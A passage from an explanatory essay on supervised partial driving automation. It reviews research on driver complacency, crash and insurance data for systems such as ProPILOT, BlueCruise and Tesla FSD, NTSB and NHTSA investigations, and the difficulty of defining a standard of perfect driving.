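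Moray and Inagaki are therefore right about the label, but rational checking does not guarantee safety. Safety also requires the driver to know how often the machine makes mistakes, and a clean record is weaker evidence than it feels. If dangerous errors arise independently and at a constant rate, a driver who has seen none in n miles can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 faultless miles, the car could still make a dangerous error every 1,000 miles. To be equally confident from experience alone that it would crash less than once in 500,000 miles, the driver would need 1.5 million faultless miles, more than most people drive in a lifetime.

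### The picture of the road goes out of date

Drivers who look away lose situation awareness, and if the automation fails suddenly, they may not have time to regain it. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, a study of how people assign blame, points out that drivers can also lose it with their eyes on the road, because their minds tend to wander when driving is monotonous.

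The worst results come from experiments in which the automation fails while the driver is busy. In a 2008 simulator study, every participant veered off the road when the automation failed just before a bend while they were doing a task on a display in the car. *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) describes that study and reports two simulator experiments on what happens when drivers have to step in often. In these experiments, with 24 and 27 people, drivers needed to intervene about every three minutes.

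Participants responded quickly to a stop sign, a pedestrian stepping out or a braking car ahead, but they often failed to react when the automation stopped working at low speed. In one experiment, the car slowed to 11 km/h as it approached a red light, and the automation then switched off 12 to 20 metres before the junction. The car rolled through the light unless the driver braked. Making failures more frequent therefore doesn't solve the whole problem, because drivers who expect a failure still need a cue that one has happened.

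Automation can also improve awareness. A driver who doesn't have to hold the lane has more attention to spare for the side roads and the mirrors. De Winter and other colleagues had reviewed the driving experiments in 2014 and found both outcomes. Drivers with a reason to look out for objects around them, such as an experimenter's instruction, could be more aware of the scene with automation than without it, while drivers who did something unrelated to driving became less aware. The effect on awareness therefore depends on what the driver does with the freed attention. An instruction to look out for things may have less effect on the hundredth commute than in a laboratory.

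### Some drivers see the hazard and still don't act

The obvious remedy is to make drivers keep their eyes on the road. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* with 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. Each supervised a car that drove itself almost faultlessly round a test track for half an hour, following another car at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved to reveal either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, leaving about three seconds before a collision. The obstacle had also been briefly visible from a bend, 14 seconds before the car reached it.

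The researchers gave 30 of the employees only loose instructions to supervise the car. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself, so nobody crashed.

For the other 76, the car did not brake, and a system reminded them to watch the road if they looked away for too long. Sixteen of them read a short manual before driving. After 15 minutes, their cars drifted into the next lane, and six did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the rubbish bag, and all five had their eyes on the road for the last five seconds.

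The remaining 60 attended a half-hour class before their drive, with videos showing that the car would not detect certain obstacles and that they would have to brake or steer. Sixteen of them still crashed, bringing the total to 21 of 76, or 28%. Half of the trained drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of those 30 crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who didn't have to. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that holding the wheel helped.

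Many of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle, or realised too late that it wouldn't. They rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. Half an hour of smooth driving had apparently influenced some of them more than the class had. Victor and colleagues concluded that drivers have to understand that they need to act, not just see the threat.

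Participants rated their trust after the event, so the ratings may partly be explanations for what they had just done. Looking away also still mattered. In the trained group, 38% of those who crashed had glanced away from the road in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't. The setting also made it easier to do nothing, because there was no other traffic and a backup safety driver was on board. Some participants said that hitting the obstacle would probably not have been dangerous. Nobody met the same obstacle while driving manually, so the experiment can't show how many of the 28% would have crashed anyway.

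Other studies suggest a similar gap between seeing a hazard and acting on it. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, drivers using the automation made their first evasive manoeuvre significantly later than manual drivers and left less time before a collision, but they were not consistently slower to look at the hazard. In *Do you trust me?*, participants spent a couple of hours on public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself, while an experimenter in the back seat secretly steered. When the car later swerved around a suddenly revealed hazard, most of them did not intervene. The researchers took this as a sign of trust, although not intervening was also the right choice because the car was handling the hazard. Each time a car avoids a hazard by itself, the driver has more reason to wait next time.

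### Skills may fade

A driver who notices the error and decides to act still has to steer and brake well. Bainbridge expected these skills to fade without use, and most of the evidence for this comes from aviation. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* cites Air France flight 447. In 2009, an airspeed sensor on the aircraft gave faulty readings, the automation handed control to the pilots, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic. Airlines' guidelines now recommend regular practice in manual flying. The US Federal Aviation Administration has issued several alerts with the same advice, according to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*.

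The crash is a weak example of fading skill, however. The accident report listed the crew's lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the causes, which suggests that they had never learned the skill rather than lost it. An experiment to test whether skills fade would have to compare the same people before and after a long period of using automation.

Skill loss is probably a smaller danger for car drivers for now. People who use partial automation on motorways still drive by hand through towns and car parks, so they keep practising ordinary steering and braking. Few drivers ever practise the hard swerve that an emergency may require, with or without automation. The problem should grow as automation spreads to city streets.

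### Does more automation make failures worse?

The mechanisms described so far suggest that automation improves performance while it works but makes people less able to cope when it doesn't. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested this trade-off in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, mainly from aviation and process control. Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, call the idea the lumberjack hypothesis, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls.

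Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Onnasch and colleagues divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it covered later stages or did more of the work within a stage. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and people's performance. It runs from −1, when performance always falls as automation increases, to +1, when it always rises.

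As automation increased, routine performance tended to improve (average correlation 0.51), but performance after the automation broke down tended to get worse (−0.34). Situation awareness also tended to fall (−0.29). The harm was most likely to appear when a system moved from helping people understand a situation to choosing what to do about it. Collision warnings are safer in this respect because they only help the driver understand the situation, while partial automation chooses what to do and does it.

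The evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence that people perform worse after a breakdown. Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and their results ranged from no effect to a very strong one. The meta-analysis also compared degrees of automation, not how often the automation fails. It supports the idea that drivers will cope worse with a failure of Level 2 than with a failure of cruise control, but it doesn't show that they will cope worse with a Level 2 system that fails once a year than with one that fails once a week.

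Jamieson and Skraaning accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their studies by reasonable criteria but doubt that such studies can predict performance in complex work. In their view, complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and their behavior can't be deduced from simpler experiments. They would rather study real work settings and draw design principles from those. They did not find the trade-off in their own experiment with licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator.

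Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 that this experiment was not a proper test because it had no measure of routine performance, used an unsuitable kind of automation and may have had too few participants to detect the effect. They added that the operators' own ratings did fit the hypothesis. Wickens had already defended the model against another critic, David Kaber. *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) argued that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others could answer some of Kaber's doubts about its use in design.

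The objection seems stronger for nuclear plants than for cars. A control-room crew has several people, many displays and usually some time to discuss what is happening. A driver is alone with a wheel and two or three pedals, which is much closer to the laboratory tasks in the meta-analysis. It is reasonable to expect the trade-off in cars, but its size has to be measured in studies of driving.

### A formula for supervision

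How much does it matter if drivers miss a larger share of errors when the errors themselves are rarer? For a car that the driver supervises:

crashes per mile = f × m + h

Here, f is the number of situations per mile in which the machine would crash if left alone, m is the share of these that the driver fails to rescue, and h is the number of crashes per mile that the driver causes by intervening wrongly. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) uses the same product of machine failures and failed rescues. Unlike the fixed-response model, the formula allows m to change with f.

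Drivers sometimes intervene wrongly. The participant who slept through the obstacle in the Volvo experiment pressed the accelerator when an experimenter asked for the brake. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that h is zero and that a driver without automation crashes once every 500,000 miles. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Machine | Would crash alone once every | Driver misses | Pair crashes once every |
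|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 100 miles | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 miles |
| Good | 10,000 miles | 1 in 20 | 200,000 miles |
| Excellent | 1,000,000 miles | 1 in 2 | 2,000,000 miles |

The crude machine needs correcting so often that its driver never relaxes, and together they crash half as often as the lone driver. The good machine is 100 times safer on its own than the crude one, but its driver misses 500 times as large a share of its errors. So this pair crashes five times as often as the pair with the crude machine, and two and a half times as often as the lone driver. The excellent machine's driver misses half of its errors, but it makes so few that this pair is the safest of all.

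When h is zero, replacing a machine with a better one makes the pair worse if:

m(new) / m(old) > f(old) / f(new)

The share of errors that the driver misses has to grow by a larger factor than the number of machine errors falls. If a new machine makes a tenth as many dangerous errors, the share the driver misses would have to be more than ten times as large. When h is not zero, any change in wrong interventions also counts.

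This effect has a limit, because a driver can't miss more than 100% of the errors. The good machine's driver already misses 1 in 20, so the share can grow at most twentyfold, and any machine more than 20 times safer than that one is certain to make a safer pair. Since m can never exceed 1, f × m can never exceed f. So if h stays at zero, the pair is safer than the lone driver once the machine alone would crash less than once in 500,000 miles, even if the person behind the wheel is asleep. The dangerous range therefore has to end, but it may not end until the machine is about as safe as a person.

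A rise in m, the share of errors the driver misses, can also be harmless. Suppose a machine makes 100 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, the driver misses 1% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones, and each missed error causes a crash. The driver misses 4 of the 110, or 3.6%. If engineers then remove all the obvious errors, the driver misses 30% of those that remain, about eight times as large a share, without having become any less attentive. But crashes fall from 4 to 3. The pair can crash more often than before only if the driver's behaviour changes or the new machine makes errors that the old one didn't.

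The value of m also depends heavily on the situation, so a figure from one experiment cannot simply go into the formula. In the Volvo experiment, drivers failed to prevent 28% of the staged collisions, each of which came after roughly 20 miles of driving. Taken literally, that would mean a crash about every 70 miles, but the researchers had deliberately designed a rare and difficult event. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study, none of the 32 drivers stayed in their lane when the automation reached its limit in a bend. Their hands were off the wheel, and they took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds to steer. Paying more attention might not have kept them in their lane, since they also had to get their hands back on the wheel.

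### The valley of degraded supervision

Koopman and Osyk developed their model for companies that test self-driving prototypes on public roads with a human supervisor on board. They suggest a similar approach could apply to highly capable cars sold to the public. They divide a machine's progress into five regions.

| How often the machine fails dangerously | What the supervisor can do |
|---|---|
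| Frequently | The machine barely works, and the supervisor should stop the test |
| Moderately often | The supervisor expects trouble soon and stays alert, but may tire or respond badly |
| Infrequently | The supervisor loses focus and may respond late or wrongly |
| Very infrequently, and it detects most of its own failures | Even a fairly disengaged supervisor may cope, given enough warning |
| Essentially never | The supervisor is there in case this belief turns out to be wrong |

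The danger is greatest when failures are rare but still frequent enough that the car is unsafe without a good supervisor. Koopman and Osyk call this the "valley of degraded supervision". The hypothetical good machine, which would crash every 10,000 miles, is in this valley.

Their curves are hypothetical too. One is for supervisors who cope relatively well, and the other is for supervisors who cope less well. With the weaker supervisors, there is a range in which the test car is less safe than an ordinary human-driven car. Better supervision can keep the test car safe enough throughout. The valley is therefore a risk that a company has to rule out, and its depth and position are unknown. The recovery when failures become very rare also depends partly on the machine's warnings, so a car that gives no warning of its remaining errors might stay in the valley longer.

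A company testing automated cars should tighten supervision as the machine goes from immature to moderately good. It may be tempted to relax it instead, because its supervisors seem to have less and less to do. The company can shorten its supervisors' shifts, retrain them and watch them for inattention. A carmaker has much less control over its customers, who may be tired before they set off.

To find out whether privately owned cars are in such a valley, researchers would have to measure m at several values of f, after drivers have got used to each machine. The experiments by de Winter and colleagues staged an event every three minutes, and Volvo's staged one or two in half an hour. If a car would crash by itself once every 10,000 miles, observing 100 potential crashes would take a million miles of driving. That is far more than any simulator study can provide, but owners of partially automated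 cars together cover that distance quickly.

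## Has supervised automation made driving safer?

Crash records should be able to show whether a driver using partial automation is safer than a driver alone. So far, they contain no convincing evidence that the automation prevents crashes. The evidence is much better for automatic emergency braking, a simpler technology that usually comes with partial automation.

### Emergency braking works

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision looks imminent and the driver has not braked hard enough or at all. Most cars that have it also have a forward collision warning. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) cites two US studies, each covering several carmakers, which estimated that the braking system cuts rear-end crashes by 49% to 50%.

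Emergency braking adds a second chance to avoid a crash without taking any work away from the driver. It almost never acts, so drivers have little opportunity to learn to depend on it, and most leave it switched on all the time. Partial automation takes over routine driving work, which removes much of the driver's reason to watch. Because buyers can get emergency braking without partial automation, partial automation counts as a safety feature only if it makes driving safer than emergency braking alone does.

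### What the insurers' researchers found

The main studies come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI). HLDI's claims data come from insurers that cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States. In 2021, HLDI compared claim rates for cars of the same models with different equipment (IIHS, 2024).

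Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 with collision warning and emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than those without. Rogues that also had ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation, showed no further reduction. Among BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017, cars with warning and emergency braking had 13% fewer such claims, and cars that also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, had 25% fewer. Adding lane centring, which turns adaptive cruise control into partial automation, made no significant difference.

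Even the 25% may come mostly from emergency braking rather than cruise control. Cicchino found that BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had a better emergency brake, which combined radar with a camera. On some models this brake worked at all speeds, while the basic version stopped working above 35 mph.

Insurance claims are a crude measure of how partial automation affects safety, because they include car-park scrapes and don't record the type of road. The results can also change as data accumulate. In a 2019 bulletin, HLDI reported early evidence that ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes, but the 2021 study did not confirm this.

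Cicchino therefore looked for the same models in police crash records from 17 states between 2013 and 2022. She counted only crashes that partial automation might prevent, in which the car hit the vehicle ahead or drifted out of its lane on a motorway or similar road. She compared crashes per mile driven, adjusting for state, model year, and the driver's age and gender.

Compared with Rogues without emergency braking, rear-end crash rates were 49% lower for Rogues with it, 54% lower for those that also had adaptive cruise control, and 62% lower for those with ProPILOT Assist, a partial automation system. Cicchino then repeated the comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use ProPILOT Assist and its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. If the system were preventing the crashes, the difference should have shrunk or disappeared on these roads.

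The table compares the crash rates of cars with partial automation and similar cars with only one safety feature. For rear-end crashes, that feature is emergency braking. For lane departures, it is lane departure prevention, which briefly steers a drifting car back. Each ratio is the rate with partial automation divided by the rate with only the safety feature, so 0.74 means a 26% lower crash rate. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

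| | Motorways | Slow roads |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end crashes | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, lane departures | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, lane departures | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

The Nissans with partial automation did at least as well on roads where the system was hardly ever on, so something else about the cars or their owners probably explains much of the difference. Headlights may be one factor, since Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good ones and the gap in lane departures was widest after dark. People who pay extra for the system may also drive differently.

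Cicchino acknowledges a weakness in this check: she knew how many miles the cars had covered but not on which roads. If owners with partial automation did a larger share of their driving on motorways, her method would understate the system's benefit there and show a false benefit on slow roads. But to explain the whole gap in rear-end crashes on slow roads, the share of driving these owners did there would have to be only 57% of the share for other Rogue owners. That seems a large difference between owners of the same model with and without one option.

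The study could also have missed a real but modest benefit. In a test of Volvo's partial automation, drivers had it on for only 8% to 20% of their motorway miles on average. If a system prevented 30% of crashes while it was on, and drivers used it for a fifth of their motorway miles, cars with the system would have only about 6% fewer motorway crashes. The BMW result is compatible with a range from 32% fewer lane departures to 17% more, so a difference of 6% would not show up. The cars were also early designs.

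Even a very good system of this kind could prevent only a small share of crashes. In 2021, 6% of US police-reported crashes were rear-end collisions or unintentional lane departures on interstate motorways. If drivers used a perfect system for half their interstate miles, it would prevent at most 3% of all police-reported crashes, and emergency braking would already have prevented some of those. A system that also drives through towns could prevent more kinds of crash, but it could also cause crashes in more ways.

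### Two statements from one institute

In mid-2026, two senior people at IIHS seemed to disagree. Jessica Jermakian, its head of vehicle research, said of adaptive cruise control and lane centring, "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology" (Motor1, *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*). David Harkey, its president, said partial automation systems "can also have a positive safety benefit" (WTOP, 2026). Two years earlier, Harkey had compared them to power windows and heated seats.

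Neither Jermakian nor Harkey named a study. Jermakian was describing results, and her statement fits the work by HLDI and Cicchino. Harkey was describing what such systems can do, and there is some indirect support for that. Cicchino cites a study in which Cadillac drivers were less likely to brake hard when using General Motors' Super Cruise than when driving by hand in similar conditions. But less hard braking doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes, and another study found no meaningful difference in motorway crash risk between GM cars with and without Super Cruise. Jermakian's statement summarizes the evidence better, though a benefit remains possible.

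The newest insurance study, HLDI (2025), compared six bundles of driver aids on Mazdas, but none of the bundles includes lane centring, so the study doesn't show whether partial automation makes driving safer. It covered model years 2015 to 2023, according to Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026). Claims fell by up to 39%, as reported in CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026). The most noticeable added reductions came from front emergency braking that detects pedestrians and from rear emergency braking, according to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features*. These results strengthen the case for emergency braking.

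### Tesla's crash rates

Tesla presents its technology as a safety improvement. It has published lower crash rates for miles driven with Autopilot, its basic partial automation, than for miles driven with only the cars' active safety features. Unlike Cicchino, Tesla knows when the system was on, but the two sets of miles are not alike.

The biggest problem is the type of road. Interstates carried 26% of US traffic in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes, so their crash rate per mile was about a third of the rate on other roads. A system that did nothing, but that drivers used only on interstates, would therefore seem to prevent about two-thirds of crashes when compared with driving on other roads. Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of motorway driving and concluded that crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported. His adjustment for Autopilot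 can't simply be applied to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which Tesla owners also use in towns.

Comparing new Teslas with all cars on US roads creates a second problem, because those cars are nearly 13 years old on average and many have no emergency braking. The comparison therefore attributes to the automation the benefits of emergency braking and everything else that makes a new car safer. Comparing Teslas with other Teslas avoids most of this error.

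People who choose an optional system may also be older, richer or more cautious than those who don't, and they may switch it off when the road becomes difficult. Cicchino notes that drivers use partial automation less on sharper bends, where cars are more likely to run off the road, so the hardest miles tend to count as manual driving.

The definition of a crash can also bias the result. Counts of airbag deployments leave out many minor collisions that appear in police records, so crash rates based on these two sources are not fairly comparable. A carmaker also has to decide how to classify a crash when the driver takes over just before impact. If it counts only crashes with the system still on, it attributes that crash to the human driver.

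Federal crash reports do not solve these problems. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required carmakers to report serious crashes if partial automation was in use at any point in the preceding 30 seconds. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while Ford had reported 35. Most of Tesla's reports came from data that its cars sent automatically, whereas Ford usually had to hear about a crash from someone, so the difference does not show that Teslas are more dangerous. In a comment to the regulator, IIHS (2026) also complained of duplicate records and asked for standardised mileage figures, which are needed to turn the reports into crash rates.

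### The Ford BlueCruise crashes

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) is the most detailed account of how a driver and a car both miss the same hazard, which crash rates can't explain. It comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot order recalls. The NTSB examined two nighttime crashes in early 2024, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation, hit a stationary car at more than 70 mph. Neither the car nor the driver braked or steered away in either crash, and three people died in total.

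The San Antonio driver had been following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds, he looked at the central screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time. He glanced at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. Ford's driver-monitoring camera still rated him attentive, because it warned drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the five-second count.

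In the Philadelphia crash, the driver had been drinking, had cannabis in her blood and was probably using her phone. She was driving at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The car warned her to look at the road 26 seconds before the crash. Three seconds later it recorded that her eyes were back on the road, but its camera could not distinguish between a driver looking at the road and a driver looking at a phone held in front of the road.

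The Fords' failures were predictable. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and trigger needless braking. Ford did not state this specifically in the owner's manual. The emergency brake relied on the same kinds of sensor and needed strong evidence before braking. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect such a system to respond to a stationary car at night and at motorway speed. Both the automation and its backup therefore failed in the same situation, and the driver got no warning that could have helped.

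An attentive driver could have seen the danger in both crashes. Each time, the driver in front had swerved around the stationary vehicle moments earlier, though in Philadelphia that driver then lost control and hit the barriers. The NTSB blamed the San Antonio crash on distraction caused by overreliance on the automation. It blamed the Philadelphia crash on the driver's impairment as well as distraction and overreliance. It also named as contributing factors the Ford system's inability to detect the stationary car in San Antonio and the speeding that the system permitted in Philadelphia.

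Better emergency braking could have made the San Antonio crash much less severe. From September 2029, a US standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, in daylight and in the dark. The NTSB calculated that if the San Antonio car had braked at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74. That reduction lowers the estimated chance of a serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

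The investigation also showed how easily such crashes go unreported. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company.

### Tesla's recall and the open investigations

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 crashes at emergency scenes. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autopilot's controls were insufficient to prevent misuse, according to Digital Trends (2026). Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis but sent out a software update that made alerts more prominent and could suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was enough, citing crashes in cars that already had it.

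Two further investigations concern FSD, which obeys traffic signals and changes lanes but is still Level 2. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating 2.9 million cars after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. According to CNA, the agency said the system had "induced vehicle behavior that violated traffic safety laws". In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded an earlier inquiry to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and examines whether FSD detects when glare or dust is blocking its view, and whether it then warns the driver. The upgrade followed nine crashes, one of them fatal.

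Digital Trends' timeline, which runs to October 2026, lists no outcome for any of these three inquiries. NHTSA has stated concerns but has not announced that it found FSD defective. The millions of cars are those that might have a problem, whether or not they have crashed.

A crash on 13 October 2026 closely resembles the crashes that prompted the first investigation. A Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on, so the crash can't yet count as evidence about it.

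### What drivers do while supervising

Studies that recorded people in real traffic also found, as Vasta and Biondi did, that drivers look away and do other things more often with partial automation. Drivers in those studies also looked away for longer. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) report in *Design intent gets lost in translation* that attention tends to wane as drivers get used to the system. This fits the experiments on complacency, though it doesn't show how many crashes result. The NTSB points out that drivers may choose to disengage when they think the risk is low, and a glance at a phone is less dangerous on an empty road than in heavy traffic.

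Some drivers misuse partial automation because they misunderstand it. Mueller and colleagues surveyed 1,260 owners who used partial automation in their Teslas, GMs, Fords or Nissans. Many whose cars required hands on the wheel believed they could drive hands-free for long periods. Most owners of every make also thought lane centring stayed on while they steered within the lane. In the Teslas and GMs it switched off, so a driver who edged away from a lorry might wrongly believe the car was still steering.

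Other drivers know the rules and get around them. Tesla monitors attention mainly with a cabin camera. Its manual states that this monitoring does not work if something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Digital Trends mentions reports of owners fooling the camera with plastic doll heads. NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. These reports show that the checks can fail but not how often, because people don't tend to post videos of attentive drivers.

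A driver can also satisfy a check without meaning to cheat. The man in San Antonio may simply have wanted to find his charging station, and his brief glances at the road were enough to avoid a warning. Carmakers can encourage bad habits too. Texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every US state, but when someone asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using FSD, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

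### When the driver adds the error

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 with FSD engaged was travelling along a residential street with a 30 mph limit in Katy, Texas. According to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver pressed the accelerator to 100%, which overrode the system. The car went straight on where the road ended at a junction and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing a woman inside.

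Fortune (2026) reports that the driver told police the self-driving software had been on. He also told them he had passed out, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. Prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter, according to Covering Katy, but the charge does not establish his guilt. The data show that he pressed the pedal but not why he did, and the NTSB, whose report is preliminary, has not yet determined the probable cause.

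In the supervision formula, this kind of harm belongs to h, the crashes that drivers cause by intervening wrongly. The crash shows that h is not zero, though one case can't show how large it is. A count of crashes with FSD in use in the last 30 seconds would include this one and might make the software seem at fault, but a count of crashes that the software caused would probably leave it out.

### Rescues leave no record

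The formula's other term is f × m, the rate of dangerous machine errors multiplied by the share that drivers fail to correct. Crash records show only the errors that drivers failed to correct. Digital Trends describes a driver who said that FSD did not slow down for a railway crossing in fog while a train was passing, and that he swerved only at the last moment. If his account is right, the machine made an error that could have killed him, but the error does not appear in crash statistics. Those statistics also omit the times when the automation kept a tired driver in the lane.

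Very different pairs of driver and car can therefore have the same crash record. Suppose two cars each crash once every million miles under supervision. The first would crash every 10,000 miles by itself, but its driver catches 99 of every 100 errors. The second would crash every 500,000 miles by itself, and its driver catches half of its errors. If both drivers stopped watching, the first car would crash 100 times as often as before, and the second only twice as often.

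A low crash rate under supervision is therefore weak evidence that a car could drive safely without supervision. To separate the machine's skill from the driver's, researchers would have to record each intervention and work out what the car would have done next. Counting interventions alone would overstate the machine's errors, because drivers also step in when nothing is wrong.

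## Is there a standard of perfect driving to measure against?

To count a machine's errors, researchers first have to decide what the car should have done instead. Everyone will agree if it was heading for a wall, but people will disagree if it braked hard for a plastic bag or waited eight seconds when most drivers would have gone, and no later test can settle that.

### Why driving has no answer key

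Breast screening is different from driving because the patient either has cancer or doesn't, and a biopsy or the next few years will usually show which. A perfect reader would recall every patient with cancer and nobody else. Doctors can count missed cancers and needless recalls even if they disagree about how many needless recalls they would accept to find one more cancer.

The case against a similar standard for driving has four steps. A perfect score requires knowing the right action in every situation. The aims of driving conflict, so the right action depends on how much weight each aim gets. The outcome also depends on other people, so we can't use it to tell afterwards which action was right. Finally, human drivers differ too much from one another to serve as the standard instead.

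*A review of CAV safety benchmarking* (Reed, Balcombe and colleagues, 2021), written for the British standards body BSI, found nothing in research or industry proposals that gave specific numerical guidance for any given set of operating limits. Part of the problem is that driving is, in the review's words, "an infinitely variable task" even within narrow limits. But variety alone doesn't rule out right answers, since there are infinitely many sums and each has a right answer.

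The conflict between aims does more damage. At the roadworks, the driver wants to avoid a collision, get home, obey the temporary speed limit and let the van in. Slowing down for the van is courteous, but it delays everyone behind, and one of them may be following too closely. Even a choice that is purely about safety needs weights. Suppose the car's sensors pick up a shape ahead that is a stationary vehicle with probability p. Braking hard is the better choice if:

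p × harm of hitting a vehicle > (1 − p) × harm of braking for nothing

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless hard stop, the car should brake whenever the chance of a collision without braking is above about 1 in 1,000. If a collision is only 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 1 in 100. At a chance of 1 in 200, the car should therefore brake under the first weighting but not the second. Ford's engineers faced a version of this choice when they stopped the cruise control from slowing for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph.

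The outcome of a drive also depends on other people. A driver can pull out into a gap that is much too small and avoid a crash because the oncoming driver brakes, while another can wait correctly at a red light and be hit from behind. We therefore can't use the outcome of a single drive to check whether the driving was good, the way doctors use a biopsy to check a scan.

In *The NIEON Driver Benchmark and the Two-Sided Coin for AV safety* (2022), the safety engineer Philip Koopman contrasts two human drivers a car could be measured against, a tired 16-year-old and a well-rested 50-year-old professional. A car could easily be safer than the teenager and more dangerous than the professional.

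These steps rule out a single score that ranks every piece of driving. They leave open whether any of the many candidate standards is still good enough to be useful.

### Crashes and blame

The simplest standard is that a car should never crash, but a car that is never driven also meets it. Waymo, the robotaxi company, says in its post *Benchmarking AV Safety* that no car could avoid every collision on today's roads because of how some multi-vehicle crashes unfold. The UK Department for Transport also calls zero collisions unrealistic in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles. The absence of a crash also proves little about how well a car was driven on a single trip, since most people who drive home drunk arrive safely.

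A narrower standard is that the car should never cause a crash. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye turned this into mathematics with a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It defines safe distances and proper responses, so that a car that follows the rules should not be the one to blame. For a car following another at the same speed, a simplified version of the minimum gap is:

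gap = v × ρ + v²/(2b) − v²/(2B)

Here, v is the speed of both cars, ρ is the response time of the car behind, b is the braking it can reliably achieve, and B is the hardest the car in front might brake. The full version also allows for the car behind speeding up before it responds. Suppose both cars are doing 30 metres per second (108 km/h), ρ is half a second and B is 8 m/s². If b is 6 m/s², the gap has to be 34 metres. If b is only 4 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet, the gap has to be 71 metres.

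The guarantee depends on these assumptions, which people have to choose. Cautious assumptions make the car leave a gap that other drivers will keep cutting into, while bolder ones leave it too little room if the vehicle ahead brakes harder than expected. The model also leaves out much of what people mean by good driving. Reed and colleagues give the example of adjusting speed near a pedestrian or cyclist, even when that person could not get into the car's path. A car that doesn't do this may be driving badly even if it would not be to blame for a crash.

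### Obeying the law

The first of ten draft principles for self-driving cars in Great Britain is that they should follow traffic law and the Highway Code (National Law Review, *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles*, 2026). The law falls short as a complete standard because it permits speeds that are foolish in fog and can forbid sensible actions, such as creeping over a stop line to let a fire engine through.

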